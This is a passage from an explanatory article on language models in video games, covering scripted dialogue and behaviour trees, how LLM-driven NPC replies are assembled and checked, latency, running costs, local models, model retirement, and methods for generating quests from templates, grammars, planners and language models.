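# Generative AI for video game characters and quests: player experience and failures

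## Scripted characters, procedural quests and what language models add

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character controlled by the game rather than by a player. For most of the history of video games, writers finished all of an NPC's dialogue before the game went on sale. Some games now use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write an NPC's replies during a conversation with the player. Some also use one to generate quests, the tasks a game sets its player.

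NPCs teach new players the controls, sell equipment, fight alongside the hero, keep the player company and carry the story. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven common things players do with NPCs and gives an example of each. For example, players chat with islanders in Animal Crossing: New Horizons, court a partner in Love and Deepspace, question witnesses in Ace Attorney and persuade characters in Baldur's Gate 3. In World of Warcraft, they take a quest from a character, complete it and report back. Such a quest has a goal, conditions for completing it and usually a reward. Programs could assemble simple quests from templates (procedural generation) long before language models existed.

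### Dialogue trees

Developers write all of a scripted character's lines and reactions before the game's release. Conversation with such a character usually follows a dialogue tree, a set of nodes that each contain a line for the character and a short menu of lines for the player. A ferryman's tree might have four nodes. When the player chooses a line from the menu, the conversation moves to another node.

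| Node | The ferryman's line | The player's options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Bridge is out. It's my boat or a long walk." | "What happened to it?" (go to 2); "Take me across." (go to 3); "Goodbye." (end) |
| 2 | "Spring flood. The mason won't mend it without stone." | "Take me across." (go to 3); "I'll find him some stone." (go to 4) |
| 3 | "Ten coins." | "Here." (only with ten coins in the purse; the player crosses); "Too much." (go to 1) |
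| 4 | "Then try the old quarry." | None (the program adds a quest to the player's journal; end) |

The condition in node 3 depends on the game state, which is the program's record of facts such as what the player is carrying, where they are and how far each quest has progressed. Node 4 changes that record.

Suppose the player is chasing a thief and wants to ask whether she crossed last night. The dialogue tree has no line for that question, so the player can't ask it and has to pick another line or say goodbye. To allow the question, the writers would have had to think of it before release, write an answer and some follow-ups, and decide whether the thief did cross.

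The number of replies to write also grows rapidly as a conversation gets longer. With three options at every turn and no shared branches, a five-turn conversation needs 363 replies, of which 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 are closing replies. Writers limit this number by merging branches, as in the example above, where nodes 1 and 2 both lead to node 3. As a result, many choices make no difference. In *Can AI make video games more immersive?*, Parvini (2024) described the usual quest-giver as offering a handful of options that all end with the player getting the same information and moving on.

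The menus offer fairly uniform choices. *Improving optionality in video game dialogue with Trope-Informed Design* (Rennick and Roberts, 2025) classified 355 choices from 23 role-playing games by how the options differed. In 235 of them (66%), the options differed in the social function of the line. The largest group by far, 97 choices, involved accepting or declining something. Only four offered different words for much the same thing. Players praise games for plentiful, varied options and complain when the line they want, or the one that would suit their character, is missing. In The Elder Scrolls III: Morrowind, for instance, a man offers money to whoever kills a fugitive, and the player can reveal the hiding place or lie about it, but cannot haggle over the reward. Missing options reduce what researchers call perceived autonomy, the player's sense of being able to act and speak as they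 choose.

Outside full conversations, most NPCs repeat a few short lines. Players often joke about Garrus, a companion in Mass Effect 2, who answers every approach by saying he is "in the middle of some calibrations" once the player has exhausted his dialogue. Money, development time and memory limit how many lines a game can hold. Rennick and Roberts argued in *Improving video game conversations with trope-informed design* that too much repetition can break immersion, the player's sense of being absorbed in the game's world. Hearing a character repeat the same answer in the same tone reminds the player that the character is a recording. Simple remedies include alternating between lines or changing them after events in the plot.

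### Behaviour trees and state machines

Dialogue trees cover speech. For movement and combat, developers have mostly used state machines and behaviour trees. A finite state machine keeps the character in one state at a time, such as idle, searching, fighting or fleeing, and lists the events that switch it to another. A behaviour tree arranges behaviours on branches, which the program checks repeatedly as the game runs. Students of game programming at UT Austin learn two basic kinds of branching point. A sequence runs steps in order, such as walking to a door, opening it and going through, and fails if any step fails. A selector tries alternatives, such as the door and then the window, until one works.

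The best-known early account is Isla's (2005) *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, which described the shooter's tree of about 50 behaviours, in which most decisions came from a prioritised list. For example, an ally near a vehicle has three options, in order of priority: get in if the player has got in, fight, or get in anyway. The program runs the first item whose conditions hold, and a higher item can interrupt at the next check, so the ally breaks off a firefight when the player climbs aboard. Much of a creature's personality comes from what the developers add to its list. The cowardly grunts, for instance, have an inordinate number of reasons to retreat. Isla wanted the system to let players look at a character and guess why it was doing what it did.

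Language models have not displaced these methods. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 research papers on game characters that use language models and on similar agents in virtual worlds. In 15 of them, the model produces speech but does not control movement or game state. Killer on Board, one of the research games covered, uses a behaviour tree to switch between states and a small language model for dialogue.

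### Façade and free conversation before language models

Letting players type their own words is the obvious solution when a menu lacks the option they want. Text adventures did this decades ago, but their failures to understand ordinary English discouraged the industry from pursuing the idea. Mateas (2004) wrote in *Games and Natural Language Understanding* that commercial designers avoided natural language "like the plague".

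In Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern's game Façade (2005), the player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage breaks down during the evening, and can type anything, about eight words at a time. Mateas and Stern (2005) wrote rules that reduce the player's text to one of about 30 dialogue moves, such as agreeing with Trip or praising Grace, without trying to solve language understanding in general. The characters then react to the move. The rules match fragments of text. In an example from *Natural Language Understanding in Façade*, the word "hello" anywhere in the text signals a greeting, "grace" signals who is meant, and the two together make a greeting to Grace. "Grace isn't telling the truth" counts as criticism. Text that matches nothing goes into a catch-all category. Mateas and Stern made the rules loose on purpose because they preferred characters who find some meaning in an odd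 sentence to characters who keep saying "huh?"

*New Interactive Drama in the Works (Part 3)* (2007), a design diary from Façade's makers, estimates that a third of the characters' responses were satisfying, a third fair and a third frustrating. It also estimates that the rules misinterpreted the player in around 20% of all inputs, and that in around 40% the characters had no good response, even when the rules had interpreted the input correctly. The lack of written dialogue was a bigger problem than misinterpretation, and nobody could write enough of it. The game designer Richard Evans, whom the diary quotes, drew a harsher lesson. He argued that free typing raises an expectation the game then fails to meet, and that this disappointment made Façade's real innovations look worse than they were.

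Designers still disagree about whether a better menu would do instead. Rennick and Roberts, who are hopeful, looked at 6,962 changes of speaker in recorded telephone calls. People answered a request for information with a plain statement 82% of the time. They immediately agreed with an opinion 53% of the time and rejected it 1% of the time. If real speakers make so few kinds of move, a menu might cover most of them. Façade's makers estimated from records of play that a player might want to react in a dozen or more ways at any one moment, and in hundreds of ways if shades of meaning count. The two estimates are hard to compare because the first concerns kinds of act and the second concerns things people want to say. Telephone calls are also much more polite than conversations in a game about a murder or a divorce. A menu is probably enough for accepting a quest but not for questioning a suspect.

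### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that calculates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this by training on an enormous quantity of writing, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To produce a reply, it picks a likely next piece, adds that to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Whatever the player types becomes part of the text, and the model can always continue it, so it doesn't need a list of permitted inputs. If a player asks a ferryman about a thief, a ferryman who runs on a language model will have an answer even if no writer scripted one.

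Hsu and colleagues built two versions of a small game about campus life, one scripted and one that mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. At one point the player has to befriend a fellow student. In the scripted version, the player can choose a question about interesting spots around the school, and the student recommends a lake. In the language model version, a player typed a compliment on the student's looks and asked whether she was popular. No writer had foreseen this question or prepared a reply. The student blushed and said that she had a lot of friends, but that it mostly meant being swamped with work.

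AI Dungeon, a text adventure by Nick Walton, then a student, had given a large audience the same freedom in December 2019. It ran on GPT-2, a model far weaker than those in use now. PC Gamer's *This AI writes a text adventure while you play it* said that players would get a response to basically anything, and that it would probably be surprising. The game's operator later limited that freedom with a content filter.

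The ferryman will answer even if the game contains no thief, and he may invent details such as her coat. A fluent statement that is false in the game's world is called a hallucination. The usual defence is grounding, which means supplying the model with game state and background facts so that its text agrees with them. In a 2024 demonstration of the combat game Mecha BREAK, players could ask a mechanic named Martel to change the colour of their war machine. For her answer to be correct, the model must be given data on which machine the player owns and which colours the game offers. Mian and colleagues found grounding in the state of the world in 29 of the 42 papers they examined.

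### Three uses of generative AI in games

People who argue about "AI in games" often mean different practices. One is live generation, in which the model runs during play. In Retail Mage, by the studio Jam & Tea, players staff a magical furniture shop and can tell the system what they want to do with an object, such as tearing a page from a book to write a customer a note. The program then generates the result and the customers' comments on it.

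With pre-generation, a language model writes text before release, so people can review it and the model doesn't run during play. The publisher Ubisoft's Ghostwriter tool helps its writers with some NPC dialogue. In BPST, a research system in the survey by Mian and colleagues, a model writes each branch of a conversation in several emotional tones before launch, and a simple learning algorithm chooses among them during play. To the player, a character with pre-generated lines is still a scripted character. The lines may be more numerous and varied, but the player still can't ask about the thief unless a person or a model put that question in the menu.

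Studios also use generative AI to produce art, code and voices, so a game can contain plenty of AI-generated material while all its characters follow scripts written by people. Industry surveys tend not to separate these uses from AI-driven characters. Parvini noted that nearly half of the developers in a January 2024 Game Developers Conference report said their workplace used generative AI tools. That figure doesn't show how many of them had ever used a model to generate a character's dialogue.

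Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, classifies AI content by when it is generated. Its *Content Survey*, which developers complete before release, has a "Pre-Generated" category for anything AI tools helped make during development, including dialogue, art and code. "Live-Generated" covers anything the tools make while the game is running. Developers in that category must also describe their guardrails, the components that check or block what goes into a model or comes out of it. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, Valve narrowed the form in January 2026 to material that players encounter, which excludes coding helpers and similar tools. A buyer still cannot tell from the category alone whether a model wrote the characters' dialogue or made background art.

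### What developers hope for

The hope is that live generation will let a game world react to whatever the player thinks of. Michael Yichao, a cofounder of Jam & Tea, told Parvini that he wanted a world "more able to meet players at their creativity", and was pleased that players had taken to flirting with the furniture shop's customers. Brian Tanner, whose company Artificial Agency sells an engine for such characters, expected designers to become more like directors, who give a character a background and a motive and let it improvise. Both men had a product to promote, but Yichao acknowledged that endless dialogue is no achievement in itself, saying that "content without meaning is just endless noise".

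Mian and colleagues point out that a script guarantees that a character stays consistent with what its writers intended. An open model lacks this guarantee because it produces exchanges that nobody planned or can check beforehand. Hybrid dialogue mixes written options or a fixed story line with generated text in an attempt to keep some of the benefits of each. Mian and colleagues think hybrid designs have the clearest path to commercial use, though only two of the 42 papers they reviewed tested one.

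## How a language-model character produces a reply

A language model takes in text and returns text, drawing only on its training and whatever the program sends it. Ordinary game code does everything else, such as opening a door, adding to a score or moving a character's lips. Hsu and colleagues published the instructions for one character in their campus game, a fellow student whom the player has to befriend, so readers can follow one of her replies from start to finish.

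### Assembling the prompt

An exchange begins when the player types or speaks a message. A speech recogniser converts spoken messages to text, and any errors it makes are passed to the model. The program then builds a prompt, the complete text that the model will continue. The student's prompt has about 190 words of instructions, plus a profile of her and a description of the school.

| Part of the prompt | What it contains for the student |
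|---|---|
| Persona | She is a student and talks like one; her character profile follows |
| Situation | The player is a freshman who is organising a culture week and wants to make friends |
| Rules | Stay in character; never mention AI, prompts or scores; use at most 150 characters |
| Game state | Her favourability towards the player starts at 20; at 100 she agrees to become a project partner |
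| Background | Facts about the school |
| Output format | One reply and one whole number, the change in favourability, with a suggested range of -5 to 15 |

The model keeps nothing between requests. The instruction to remember earlier details works only if the program resends the earlier messages with each new one.

A small game can send the model all its background with every request. In the detective game of *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025), players question suspects aloud, and each request includes the full background document. A role-playing game with hundreds of characters has too much background for this to be practical, so it needs retrieval, a search that picks out the few facts relevant to the player's message. Andreasen and Esterle (2025), in *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory*, gave each character two stores, one for past conversations and one for facts about the world.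 Their system turns each entry and the player's message into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the message's list with those of the entries by cosine similarity, which treats two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way. The system adds the closest entries to the prompt and saves the finished exchange in the conversation store. A search took less than 0.042 seconds even with 1,000 entries.

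Retrieval works well when the player names what they want to know about. "Who owns the mill?" will find the entry on the mill, but "Any news?" matches no particular entry, although the player may be hoping to hear about a quest.

### From the model's output to the game

The model then has to generate the student's answer as JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. The game might receive {"reply": "Come and see the lake with me.", "favorability change": 8}. In 33 of the 42 papers in Mian and colleagues' survey, the model is asked for structured output of this kind.

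The engine, the part of the program that runs the game's rules, then has to check the answer. It may not be valid JSON, or the reply may exceed 150 characters because the model counts characters poorly. Hsu and colleagues' template puts the number in quotation marks, so a model that copies it closely may return the text "8" where the game expects a number. When a check fails, the engine can repair the answer, ask the model again or use a line written in advance.

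If everything is in order, the game displays the reply. A voiced game also sends it to a speech synthesiser, and a separate animation system normally supplies the gestures. Only four of the surveyed papers cover gestures. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists tests for voiced characters that text games can skip: how long the player waits for the first sound, whether the character recovers from an interruption, how well speech recognition works over the game's noise, and whether the character does what it has just said it will do.

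### What the model decides and what the engine decides

The friendship task ends when favourability reaches 100. The student starts at 20 and each turn adds at most 15 points, so the player needs at least six turns; five perfect turns bring the score only to 95. A player who earns 5 points every turn needs 16 turns, and losing 5 points in a single turn raises the minimum to seven.

The model writes the student's dialogue and assigns points to each message from the player. The engine stores the score, adds the points and ends the task at 100. Designers can set the pace by changing the starting score, the target score or the range of points per message, but they can't specify which messages earn 15 points. The only guidance in the prompt is that the relationship progresses if the player is natural, sincere and tactful. Two players who type the same compliment may get different numbers of points.

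The prompt calls the range "suggested", and a model might return 80. An engine that added this number unchecked would complete the friendship in one turn. It is safer to limit the change in code:

new score = old score + min(15, max(-5, change))

This division of labour can also leave the model and the engine with different scores. The instructions give the starting score and state that the student will agree to a partnership at 100, but the model outputs only the latest change. Unless the program inserts the current score into each prompt, the model has to keep track of the total itself. The student could then agree to the partnership while the engine's score is 85, and the game would continue as if she had not agreed.

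Characters who act as well as talk need the same division. The game gives the model a list of permitted actions, the model returns the name of one with any details it needs, and the engine carries it out if the rules allow. Developers call this tool calling or function calling. AI and Games Conference's *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026) describes Qualcomm's system for the shooter Starship Troopers: Extermination. The system uses a language model to turn a player's spoken order and the live game state into a plan for the squad, with dialogue and actions, and the game's existing code moves the soldiers. GROMIT, a research system in the survey, goes further and has the model write new code during play. Its designers choose in advance which parts of the scene the model can see, so that the code doesn't alter things it shouldn't.

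### What the research systems contain

Mian and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers from January 2022 to February 2026 and screened 377. (They report 384 papers before removing duplicates, but their counts for the three databases add up to 377.) Two reviewers read the titles and abstracts and dropped 327 papers. They scored the remaining 50 on five criteria worth up to one point each, such as whether a paper described its model clearly and tested its system, and kept the 42 that scored at least three points.

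Only 20 of the 42 are about characters that players meet. The other 22 cover simulated societies, training programs and agents that gather resources in Minecraft, often with no player present. The counts below therefore describe research on agents in virtual worlds in general.

| Component | What it does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in game state | Puts facts such as inventory and nearby objects into the prompt | 29 (69%) |
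| Output rules | Restrict what the model may write and in what form | 29 (69%) |
| Short-term memory | Sends the recent conversation again | 25 (60%) |
| Planning | Breaks a goal into steps | 23 (55%) |
| Knowledge base | Stores facts about the game's world | 18 (43%) |
| Reflection | Has the model review earlier output or events | 16 (38%) |
| Long-term memory | Stores or summarises older events | 13 (31%) |
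| Retrieval | Finds relevant stored entries | 6 (14%) |
| Guardrails | Check or block text during play | 2 (5%) |

The survey calls short-term memory and grounding "near-universal", but that overstates rates of 60% and 69%. Some of the gap comes from agents that never hold a conversation. Retrieval may be rare because research games tend to be small enough to do without it. The lack of guardrails has no similar justification, since most of the papers rely on instructions in the persona prompt, which determined players can get around.

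Player-facing systems also usually ground the model in the game world with a flat list of objects that leaves out how they relate in space. The list might include a key and a desk but not the fact that the key is under the desk, so the model has to guess when a player asks where to look.

### The main architectures

In the most common design, which appears in 24 papers and was used by Hsu and colleagues, a single model receives all its input in one prompt and returns one answer. Developers like this design because they can add it to a commercial engine such as Unity or Unreal with a request to an outside service. It has no separate step for planning a reply or checking a draft, so the character will be weak if the prompt is weak.

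Seventeen papers combine a model with a planner. After each failure, DEPS, a Minecraft agent, describes what happened, explains why the step failed, makes a new plan and selects the next goal. This suits long tasks such as mining a diamond, but it is mostly wasted effort for conversation, and each extra request to the model adds delay and cost.

Other systems divide the character among several models. Immersive Tailoring, a virtual reality system, uses seven modules, including ones for speech, pose, personality and the surrounding scene. Developers can improve one module without changing the others, but slow modules delay the reply. The module that interprets the scene took 3.2 seconds on average.

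Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023, gives its characters long-term memory and reflection. They store what happens to them, draw conclusions from it and use those conclusions later. People rated the complete version as more believable than versions without some of its parts. The added parts require more requests to the model, and the store of memories keeps growing.

Some systems combine a language model with older game AI, leaving movement and tactics to a behaviour tree or a similar method. The character is somewhat less spontaneous because it can only do what the tree contains, but it doesn't freeze when the model is slow. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), the game writes a short summary to a file every five seconds, with the player's health, the number of surviving enemies and a few other facts. A model reads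 the summary and returns a digit from 0 to 3, which selects the enemies' strategy. The enemies keep fighting under the old strategy during the 5 to 30 seconds the model takes to answer.

### Pre-generation

The systems in three of the surveyed papers pre-generate their lines. BPST, which has several emotional versions of each line, selects one in less than a second. It favours the tone that the player has responded to best so far.

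*Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems* (2026) applies the idea to whole stories. One prompt sets out the rules of the world, another has the model write the author's intended storyline, and a third produces alternative branches that should fit the characters and theme. Each point in the story has both the intended branch and the alternatives, and the program chooses among them based on what the player does.

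A character whose lines are all generated in advance can't compose a reply to an unexpected message. A program can match a typed question to the nearest stored answer, but if the question is really new, that answer is wrong. A model can write far more stored answers than Façade's makers could, but somebody still has to review them, and reading 100,000 lines at ten seconds each takes about 278 hours.

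### Delay

Of the 42 papers, 32 treat speed as a concern, but only seven give measurements. Mian and colleagues report response times of 2.6 to 15 seconds for large models on a provider's servers. Game research often cites a target of under one second. The range comes from just three systems. A text game running on GPT-4 took 15 seconds, and 40% of its participants named the delay as a problem. Immersive Tailoring took 5.2 seconds for an ordinary exchange and 7.3 when the user was redesigning the character. GROMIT took between 2.6 and 10.6 seconds to generate code rather than conversation. The other four papers timed different things, such as picking a prewritten line or generating an entire behaviour tree, which took 147 seconds.

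These models are also old: GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. GROMIT ran the same scenes on both, and the newer model cut the time from 10.6 to 5.2 seconds in one scene and from 5.6 to 2.6 in another. Since one change of model can halve the delay, the survey's range is a poor guide to what a studio would get today. In the more recent *TactiNavi* (2026), a system that coaches players on strategy, the median time to generate a reply was 2.07 seconds, and 5% of replies took longer than 5.48 seconds. A coach may give longer answers than a character, but two seconds with an occasional wait of five or more is probably closer to current practice than 15 seconds.

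How much a delay matters depends on the game. A suspect in a murder mystery can pause before answering, but five seconds is too long for a soldier to respond to "Get down!" Most of the surveyed experiments used short sessions, text or turn-based play and no competitive pressure, which make waiting easier to tolerate. Research contests have also allowed long waits. The Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge 2025 gave characters up to seven seconds per response on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, according to *Efficient Tool-Calling Multi-Expert NPC Agent for Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue* (2025).

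Developers can also make a wait feel shorter. The detective game in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* sends each sentence to the speech synthesiser as soon as the model finishes it, so the suspect starts talking while the model is still writing. The game then can't check the whole reply before the suspect speaks, so if a guardrail finds something wrong in the third sentence, the player has already heard the first two.

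Another method is to give the character something to do during the delay. In one virtual reality experiment, *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), an agent that looked away and made small thinking gestures seemed faster, more natural and more human than one that stood idle. Progress bars didn't improve people's impression of the agent and drew their eyes away from its face. The agents in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) picked at random from three thinking gestures and six filler lines during waits of up to 6.5 seconds. With so few fillers, a player in a long game would soon notice the repetition.

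### Running cost

Every generated line costs money, unlike a scripted line, which costs nothing to show again. Most studios that use large models pay a provider per token, the word or part of a word that a model handles as one unit. Mian and colleagues imagine a game with one million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with characters, or 50 million requests a day. They call the burden potentially significant but don't give a price, and none of the 42 papers measures cost.

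Pricing the case requires some assumptions about length. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three quarters of an English word, so the student's 190 words of instructions are about 250 tokens. Assuming another 750 tokens for her profile and the background, and 500 for the recent conversation, the input totals 1,500 tokens. The 750 is close to the smallest body of knowledge that *TactiNavi* supplied to its model (767 tokens). A reply of 150 characters is about 38 tokens, or roughly 50 with the JSON labels.

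Fifty million such exchanges a day use 75 billion input tokens and 2.5 billion output tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models. The daily bill is 75,000 × $0.10 + 2,500 × $0.50 = $8,750. The table lists the daily bill for other models, using the rate in OpenAI's *Pricing* for GPT-4.1 mini.

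| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per day | Cost per player over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $8,750 | $0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (used by Hsu and colleagues) | $0.40 / $1.60 | $34,000 | $3.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $87,500 | $8.75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $175,000 | $17.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $875,000 | $87.50 |

The most expensive model here costs a hundred times as much as the cheapest. A year on Luna would cost about $3.2 million, which a game with a million daily players could probably afford. On Astra, a player who paid $60 for the game would cost the studio more than $60 within 70 days. The estimates leave out guardrails, repeated attempts and any reasoning the model writes before its answer, all of which add tokens.

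Input accounts for most of the bill, so developers can save the most on the prompt. Providers charge less for recently processed text that they have kept in a cache. If every request to Luna reused 1,000 fixed tokens of instructions and background from the cache, the daily bill would fall to about $4,250, plus a charge for storing them. Mian and colleagues warn that a large game's state won't fit into a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. That limit has risen, and Anthropic's recent models accept a million tokens. But sending 100,000 tokens of background with each exchange would cost $500,000 a day at Luna's full rate, so developers still need to choose what to send.

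Voice can easily cost more than text. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for its live voice model and bills other model use separately. If each player has 50 ten-second exchanges a day, the voice model costs about 42 cents per player per day, or about $417,000 a day for a million players.

Pre-generation is cheaper because the studio pays only once. OpenAI halves its prices for work that doesn't need an immediate answer. Generating 100,000 lines on Astra at that rate, with the same token counts, costs $875, far less than it would cost to pay people to read them.

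### Smaller models on the player's machine

A studio can avoid per-token fees by running a smaller model on the player's computer, but it then has to include large files with the game. Switching to smaller or lighter models is the most common response to delay in the survey, appearing in 14 papers, and four papers use local models.

Andreasen and Esterle tested how well this works on an ordinary desktop with an RTX 2070 Super, a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. They trained a merchant's persona into each model instead of describing it in a prompt. The training data started with 10 to 20 handwritten exchanges, and a model then produced more, which people reviewed. One trained model can play every merchant in a game world, with separate memories for each, but changing the merchant's personality requires retraining.

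The smallest model, DistilGPT-2, answered in about 0.8 seconds, but only 16% of its answers were factually correct or properly declined a question outside the merchant's knowledge. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took under two seconds and got 55% right. Mistral 7B, with about seven billion, took 5.49 seconds and got 93% right. Another language model graded 100 answers per version. A compressed version of Mistral took up a quarter of the disk space but took 34.58 seconds to answer. Accuracy fell when the training set grew from about 115 exchanges to 564, perhaps because the added examples were worse.

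The merchants ran in a text window, outside any game. Mistral alone used about 4.2 GB of graphics memory, which a modern game would need for its own graphics. All three base models came out before 2025, though, and newer work is more encouraging. *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026) trained small models on very narrow tasks for a role-playing game about battles of reputation and had them retry until a reply was good enough. If four in five replies pass and the attempts are independent, a passing reply takes 1.25 attempts on average, and three failures in a row happen less than once in a hundred. The method reached adequate quality at a predictable speed. However, a language model judged which replies passed, and it is still an open question how to do that on the player's machine.

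Small models may also make characters blander. The makers of the murder game Killer on Board found its local three-billion-parameter model too weak to give the characters distinct personalities. None of the surveyed papers measured how quality on a given task falls as the model shrinks, so for now a studio has to find out by testing its own characters.

### Failed requests and retired models

A character that depends on an outside service stops working when the service fails. Four of the surveyed papers use a scripted fallback, so the character says a stock line or plays an idle animation if no answer arrives in time. The combat game with four strategies keeps the previous strategy when a reply is missing or invalid. A sensible fallback for Hsu and colleagues' student character would be a vague remark about being late for class and a favourability change of zero. A fallback hides an occasional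 failure, but during an outage of several hours, every character in a town would give the same excuse.

Using a service also sends the player's words to another company. Mian and colleagues found that none of the 42 papers discussed the relevant privacy laws, including the American law on children's data.

Providers also retire models. OpenAI says GPT-4.1 mini, the model behind the student, will stop accepting requests on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It announced this three months ahead, on October 14, 2026, although the page with the announcement promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. When a model shuts down, so do any versions of it that a studio has trained further. Several speech models will also shut down in January 2027, so a character could lose its voice as well as the model that writes its lines.

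A replacement model may be cheaper and more capable and still change the character. For example, it may raise favourability more slowly, so that a friendship that used to take eight turns takes 20. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the output, speed and cost. Comparing output is harder for a game than for most software because there is no single correct reply. Even with randomness set to zero, a small change in the prompt can alter the reply. Mian and colleagues found no testing method in the papers they reviewed that deals with updated or retired models, and two of the systems rely on model versions that no longer exist.

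A studio may stop working on a single-player game after a year or two, while people go on playing it for decades. If the game uses a model hosted by another company, somebody has to keep paying for the model and replacing it for as long as the characters are supposed to talk. A local model or pre-generated lines stay in the game's files and keep working.

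## How quests are generated and why they go wrong

A character's reply only has to make sense, but a quest must also ask for something the player can do and the engine can detect. A quest consists of an initial state, a goal condition, a set of allowed actions, a reward and a reason in the story. In a simple example, an innkeeper named Hanna wants a stolen heirloom back.

| Part | Hanna's quest |
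|---|---|
| Initial state | The player is at the inn with 30 coins. The ring is in the locked mill. Corin, a trader at the market, sells the mill key for 20 coins |
| Goal condition | Hanna has the ring |
| Allowed actions | Walk, buy, unlock, pick up, give |
| Reward | 50 coins |
| Story reason | The ring belonged to Hanna's mother, and a thief hid it in the mill |

Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the player can do it, and effects, which change the game state. To give Hanna the ring, the player must have it and be in the same place as her. Afterwards Hanna has the ring and the player doesn't. If s<sub>0</sub> is the initial state, the quest is solvable when some sequence of allowed actions a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, ..., a<sub>n</sub> leads to a state s<sub>n</sub> that meets the goal condition, with

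s<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i-1</sub>)

and with every action's preconditions true at the moment the player tries it. Hanna's quest has a solution in seven steps: walk to the market, buy the key, walk to the mill, unlock it, pick up the ring, walk back to the inn and give Hanna the ring.

The story reason plays no part in this test. A writer could change the ring's history without affecting whether the player can finish, and good prose can't fix a quest that has no solution. Värtinen, Hämäläinen and Guckelsberger (2022), in *Generating Role-Playing Game Quests With GPT Language Models*, collected 978 quests from six role-playing games and listed their ingredients, such as the objective, the first tasks, the quest-giver, the reward and any enemies. The list covers roughly what a quest-giver tells the player, and it omits preconditions and effects because they belong to the game's code.

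A quest can also start out solvable and become impossible later. If the player spends 15 of their 30 coins on supper, they can no longer afford the key, and the quest is stuck unless the game offers a way to earn more. Designers therefore want the goal to stay within reach whatever the player does, not only at the start.

### Templates, grammars and planners

A template is a quest with blanks in it, such as "[Giver] wants [item] back. It's in [place]." The Elder Scrolls II: Daggerfall (1996) built many of its quests this way, and the "radiant" quests in The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim (2011) choose details such as the target and the location while the game runs. With 12 givers, 20 items and 15 places, a program can make 3,600 quests from this one template. These quests all send the player on the same errand, but they are dependable because a designer has tested the pattern and the program can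 put the item in the named place when it creates the quest.

Doran and Parberry (2011) took a more general approach. According to Värtinen and colleagues, the pair analysed 750 quests from four popular role-playing games, looked for a common structure and turned it into a grammar, a set of rules for building a whole out of smaller parts. A simple grammar for quests about stolen heirlooms could have three rules.

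| Part of the quest | What the program may replace it with |
|---|---|
| Recover an item | Get the item, return to its owner and hand it over |
| Get an item | Go to it and pick it up, or find whoever has it and do them a favour |
| Do a favour | Carry a message, defeat an enemy or recover another item |

Because a favour can mean recovering another item, one quest can contain a second, which can contain a third. For example, Corin might have Hanna's ring and agree to hand it over once the player recovers his stolen scales. The steps always come in a sensible order, but the program can produce "go to it and pick it up" for a ring in the mill even when the mill is locked, so it still has to check the result against the game state.

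A planner starts from the game state and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For Hanna's ring, it would find the seven steps above. If no key existed, it would find nothing and the game would not offer the quest. Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical, since ten available actions at each step make ten million sequences of seven steps. Planners use rules of thumb to skip most of them.

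CONAN, a planning system, works out how each NPC could get what they want and turns those plans into quests. Borawski, Szulc and colleagues (2026), in *From World-Gen to Quest-Line*, say such systems offer strong guarantees that a quest is logical, but need people to describe the world and its actions by hand. The guarantee depends on that description being accurate. If a flood closes the road to the mill and nobody updates the planner's data, the planner will return a route that the player can't take.

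Värtinen and colleagues criticized these older methods for producing formulaic quests that were hard to transfer to another game. They also objected that researchers had evaluated the quests using computational measures and comparisons with existing quests, without asking players what they thought.

### What a language model contributes

The most modest use of a language model is to write the quest description. The program supplies Hanna, the ring, the mill and the reward, and the model turns them into a speech for Hanna. Värtinen and colleagues saw this as one of several components. Others would choose the ingredients, write the rest of Hanna's dialogue, and connect the quest to events and objects in the game.

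A model can also create the quest itself. Borawski and colleagues had GPT-5 generate a role-playing campaign in five stages. It produced a world, ten NPCs with motives, secrets and relationships, a hero, ten connected quests, and finally a longer version of each quest with dialogue, choices and consequences. Every request included the structured output of the earlier stages, so a quest could send the player to an NPC from stage two. The model wrote all ten quests in one request to make them fit together, then expanded them one at a time.

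*High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* also supports splitting the work like this. It argues that quest generation involves plot, character and the state of the game all at once, and that putting the rules for all of these into a single prompt would be a monumental task. Letting the model decide instead gives up creative control and assumes that the model can keep track of the whole game.

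The most ambitious use is to let the model steer the story during play. In tabletop role-playing games, a human game master describes the world, decides what happens when players try something and keeps the adventure moving. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) examines language models in this role for solo players. If the player burns down the mill, a template can't handle this, but a model can describe the fire and have the player find the ring in the ashes. The program then has to record that the mill is gone, or Hanna may send the next adventurer there.

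### A quest that nobody can finish

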